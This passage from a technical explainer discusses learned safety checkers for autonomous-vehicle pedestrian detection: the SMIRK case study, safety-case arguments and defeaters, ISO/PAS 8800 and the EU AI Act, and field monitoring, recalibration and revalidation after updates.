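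The team then tested the complete system in 38 simulated scenarios that covered every pair of conditions, such as a distant pedestrian and a fast car. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, preventing 23 collisions, and in none of the 13 with a basic shape. It passed again when the team repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10%.

In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 metres a second to about 3 before impact. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away. The car was travelling at 16 metres a second and hit the pedestrian at 15.99. If it had braked hard from the start, it would have slowed to about 6. The developers measured no delay between the radar's trigger and the start of braking, but a late trigger wouldn't appear in that measurement. Both scenarios count as passes because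 the test requires only that SMIRK starts to brake.

### What the case supports

SMIRK's checker examines only objects that the detector has already classified as pedestrians, so it can't catch a pedestrian the detector overlooks. It reduces ghost braking but increases the risk of missing a pedestrian.

SMIRK's policy of "once an anomaly, always an anomaly" adds to this danger, because an object that the checker flags once remains rejected, whatever later images show. But the rule helps prevent ghost braking. Suppose the detector mistakes a traffic cone for a person and the checker flags it in 90% of images, independently each time. Without the rule, the car would brake as soon as the checker accepted one image, which has a 65% chance of happening within ten images. With the rule, the car brakes only if the checker accepts the first image, which has a 10% chance of happening.

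If the object is a real pedestrian, the same rule lets a single flagged image stop the car from braking. A car at 40 km/h is 44 metres from a person standing in the road when the time to collision reaches four seconds. At that distance, the checker may well flag the construction worker in the first image, and the car then won't brake for him even if every later image is clear. Without the rule, the car could still brake if the checker accepted the next image, taken a tenth of a second and about a metre later. At 70 km/h, SMIRK's maximum speed, the first image comes at 78 metres, where the checker discarded no correct detections in the verification. The rule is therefore most dangerous at lower speeds or when somebody steps out late.

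After a flag, the system falls back on the human driver, who is a weak fallback for an emergency brake because the brake is most useful when the driver hasn't noticed the pedestrian. In the verification images, 90% of the detections that the checker rejected were real pedestrians. The share on a real road could be much lower, because 97% of these images contained a pedestrian. Before letting the checker reject detections, a developer would need to know the share on real roads and compare the harm of hitting a person with the harm of braking for a cone. Requiring flags on several images, or letting a flag expire, would make a single bad image less dangerous.

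SMIRK's operational design domain is also very narrow. The car drives in clear daylight on a rural road with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line. Little varies between the simulated images except the clouds, and nothing appears beside the road unless the developers put it there. The simulated radar has one signature for all people and another for all shapes. The checker's rejection of cubes and pyramids in this simulation is therefore weak evidence that it would reject a dog or a rubbish bin on a real street.

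The safety case doesn't cover attacks because ISO 21448, the car safety standard the developers followed, excludes them. Borg and colleagues conclude that their evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's restricted domain. The evidence supports the claim that the checker stops SMIRK from braking for a few basic shapes in this simulator, but it doesn't show that the checker makes pedestrians safer, even in the simulator. Outsiders can find these gaps only because the developers published the requirements, the test results and the argument that connects them.

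### An argument for a learned checker

In a report for Britain's defence research laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for such arguments. Each template has claims, evidence, an argument that links them, and side claims that explain why a set of smaller claims is enough to establish a larger one. They call a reason to doubt part of the case a defeater. A rebutting defeater suggests that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim that may still be true.

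For example, suppose a developer claims that a checker catches at least 95% of the main model's errors. If the checker catches only 270 of 300 new errors, that rebuts the claim. If it catches all 300, but the developer used those images to set its threshold, that undercuts the claim. The checker may be as good as the developer claims, but showing it requires other evidence.

The table sketches a safety argument for the earlier example of a car whose network misses a pedestrian in its path once every 100,000 hours. To keep accidents at a tolerable rate, the checker had to catch 95% of these misses and brake needlessly at most once every 20 hours. The limits for the attack come from the earlier stop-sign requirement.

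| Claim | Evidence | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: these two rates keep collisions within the tolerable limit | Hazard analysis; the main model's error rate in real use; the share of errors that cause collisions | The main model misses pedestrians more often in operation than the calculation assumes |
| Detection: the checker flags at least 95% of the errors in time to stop | Natural errors from drives that neither team had seen, with separate results for rare conditions | The checker accepts too many new errors, or its developers had already used the test drives |
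| Independence: shared weaknesses don't raise joint failures above the allowed rate | A count of joint failures; a list of shared sensors, data, networks and software | A fault in the shared image processing hides the same person from both networks |
| Fallback: a flag leads to a safe outcome, and needless stops stay within the limit | Closed-loop trials, including traffic behind the car and restarting | The system ignores some flags, or stops too late |
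| Attack: an attacker with both networks' weights and one 20-centimetre sticker succeeds on at most 1% of approaches | An adaptive attack search or a mathematical guarantee, followed by physical tests | Somebody finds a sticker within these limits that succeeds more often |

The side claim has to explain how these five claims work together. For instance, the 95% detection target assumes that the fallback always works, so a case could meet that target with a fallback that seems good and still fail to meet the overall limit.

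Bloomfield and colleagues list defeaters specific to monitors, such as a confidence measure that nobody has validated, a check that takes too long, or a monitor that fails for the same reason as the sensor it checks. They also warn that a monitor that triggers too readily can make the whole system less safe, which is the main weakness of the SMIRK case. Their template avoids learned monitors because they are harder to verify. For a developer who uses one anyway, they suggest arguing from reliability instead of correctness. The developer would claim that the checker catches at least 95% of errors rather than that its design rules out mistakes.

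A developer can respond to a defeater by gathering more evidence, simplifying the design, narrowing the claim or changing the argument. To deal with the construction worker, SMIRK's developers could add people in work clothes to the training images and test again on other workers. Narrowing the claim to roads without construction workers would make the case consistent but not very useful, since a driver can't know in advance where workers will be. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest keeping answered defeaters on record so later assessors can see which doubts the developers considered and how they resolved them.

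### What standards and laws require

Most documents written specifically for learned components in vehicles are guidance. In 2020, Morikawa and Matsubara found that the functional safety standard IEC 61508 did not recommend using AI to correct faults. Newer documents accept that developers will use AI in safety functions and advise them on how to argue that it is safe.

For cars, the main document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). It covers AI that performs a vehicle function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so it applies to both the main model and a learned checker. It sets out principles for building an assurance argument for each project rather than detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk, because the uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too quickly. It also covers the vehicle's time in use, including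 field data, regular re-evaluation of the argument, and renewed validation and approval after retraining.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ideas from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a cross-industry technical report on AI in safety functions. That report classifies a component by how the system uses it and by how well existing safety standards fit its technology. For the simplest class, the existing standards may be enough.

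These documents are still changing. ISO lists the 2024 specification as due for revision, and in October 2026 it registered a project for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, the first part of a planned series of full standards. Work on two supporting reports began in June 2026, according to the German standards institute DIN. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* covers worked applications, and its *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* could meet a more pressing need, because developers still measure checkers in ways that are hard to compare.

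Other guidance relies on structured arguments too. Bloomfield and colleagues count UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, among the standards that set safety goals and expect a safety case but don't prescribe exactly how to meet the goals. EASA's machine-learning guidance isn't law, but aircraft manufacturers need the agency's approval, so in practice they have to follow the guidance or justify another approach.

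Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding where it applies, and it requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. It also calls for measures against manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause errors, so a developer subject to it can't leave attacks out of scope, as SMIRK's developers did. As adopted in 2024, the Act does not apply Article 15 directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval laws, but the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes detailed AI rules under those laws. Some other products, such as certain medical devices, fall under the article directly.

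General product law can also create duties for the maker of a checker. In the United States, a manufacturer that discovers a safety defect in its cars must report it to NHTSA and remedy it, as Zoox did in the recalls described earlier. If a fleet's logs show that a checker repeatedly accepts a dangerous error, the manufacturer may have a legal duty to act, even though no standard sets a detection rate.

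### Record the flags and look for the misses

A safety case describes a system and its surroundings at one point in time, but both change. Hodge and colleagues therefore want the system, during operation, to log any evidence that contradicts the case. They also want developers to plan how to respond immediately to an alert, judge its importance, and correct its cause.

For each flag, a useful log contains the image, the suspicion score, the threshold, the software versions, and what the fallback did. Engineers can label a sample of these flags to estimate how many were justified. Misses are harder to find because the checker accepted them and the vehicle carried on. In the earlier example of a million frames, only five of about 990,000 accepted frames were errors, so engineers would need to label about 200,000 accepted frames at random to find one.

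Later observations can make the search for failures that the checker missed more efficient. For example, if a car detects a pedestrian at 15 metres, software can trace that person back through earlier frames and list the ones where the main model found nobody and the checker raised no flag. Sudden braking by the driver and disagreements with another sensor can reveal more of these failures. As in testing before release, such searches find cases to investigate but do not give an unbiased miss rate.

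The share of inputs that the checker flags is much easier to track. In the notation used earlier, with an error rate e, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate a, this share is

$$\phi = e\,d + (1-e)\,a .$$

A change in φ can mean that the inputs have changed. A loose camera mounting or a scratched lens might double the number of flags within days. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that reports temperatures in Celsius to a system that uses Fahrenheit. A sudden fall in φ also matters, because an update that smooths the images might stop the checker from flagging unfamiliar inputs.

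But engineers can learn almost nothing from the flag rate, φ, about whether the checker still catches errors. If the main model makes one error in 10,000 inputs, and the checker has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, φ is 1.0094%. If the detection rate fell to zero, φ would still be 0.9999%. If the main model's error rate doubled, φ would rise only to 1.0188%, and engineers would need about ten million independent inputs to distinguish that rise reliably from chance. They therefore also have to keep testing the checker on new labelled errors and on stored inputs that it should flag.

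### Control recalibration

When flags become more frequent, using recent images to set a new threshold that restores the old flag rate can make the system more dangerous, even though it is the quickest remedy. Suppose flags rise from 1% to 5% in the first foggy weeks of autumn. A threshold calibrated on those weeks would accept most foggy images, although the main model might still miss pedestrians in them. An attacker could also exploit automatic recalibration by showing the cars strange but harmless objects until the threshold rises.

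If a checker starts flagging more inputs, engineers should find the cause and label some of the flagged inputs before they change the threshold. If the main model is nearly always right on them, a higher threshold may be justified. If it is often wrong, the flags are warranted, and the remedy is to improve the main model, repair the camera or restrict where the vehicle drives. Each threshold also needs a version number and an approver.

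How often a checker needs recalibration depends on its design. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a network that learns to produce its own confidence value during training. The value isn't a probability, so developers have to find a suitable threshold by testing, and repeat the tests whenever the network changes. They compare this with a method that randomly changes the parts of an input that most influenced the answer and measures how often the answer stays the same. Because this method treats the main model as a black box, it continues to work after an update. Developers may still need new evidence that its scores are valid, and the method can miss unfamiliar inputs on which the main model is consistently wrong.

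### Decide what each change reopens

An update doesn't always invalidate the whole case. The claims in the skeleton argument show which parts need new evidence:

| Change | Claims to reopen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained main model | Requirement, detection, independence, attack | The number and kinds of errors change, and so may its hidden layers |
| Retrained checker | Detection, independence, fallback, attack | It may accept different errors and raise a different number of flags |
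| Lower threshold, so more flags | Fallback | It catches at least the same errors but may stop the car too often |
| Higher threshold, so fewer flags | Detection, independence, attack | It may accept errors and stickers that it used to flag |
| New camera or image processing | All five | Both networks receive different images, perhaps at a different time |
| New fallback | Requirement, fallback | The detection rate needed depends on how often the fallback works |
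| Wider operational design domain | All five | The vehicle meets new conditions |
| Newly published attack | Attack | The earlier search may have missed it |

When the main model improves, the claims about detection and independence also need to be checked again. Terrosi and colleagues found that a better model can leave an unchanged monitor with a larger share of hard cases. Morikawa and Matsubara go further and would revalidate the whole learned system after any retraining, since nobody can trace exactly which behaviour has changed. Their rule is safer, and it needn't mean collecting all the evidence again.

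Labelling accounts for most of the cost of finding errors, but developers can reuse the labels after retraining because they describe the scene rather than the model's answer. Developers can run the new main model and checker on the old labelled drives and count the joint failures again. They also need some new drives, because the old ones stop being independent evidence once anyone has used them to improve the system. If the camera changes, the old images may no longer represent what the car receives, so much more of the evidence has to be new.

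Bloomfield and colleagues recommend weighing the risk of an update against the risk of not updating, since a delay may leave cars driving with a known fault. They suggest releasing some changes to a few vehicles first. This requires care because cars running different versions then share the road, and some problems show up much sooner than others. Ten cars driving 10 hours a day each complete 700 hours in a week. At the limit of one needless stop every 20 hours, they would make 35, so a doubling would soon be obvious. But if the main model misses a pedestrian in the car's path only once every 100,000 hours, those ten cars would take nearly three years to produce one such error. The developers therefore need the evidence about detection before the release, but they can use the first few cars to check whether the new version stops too often.
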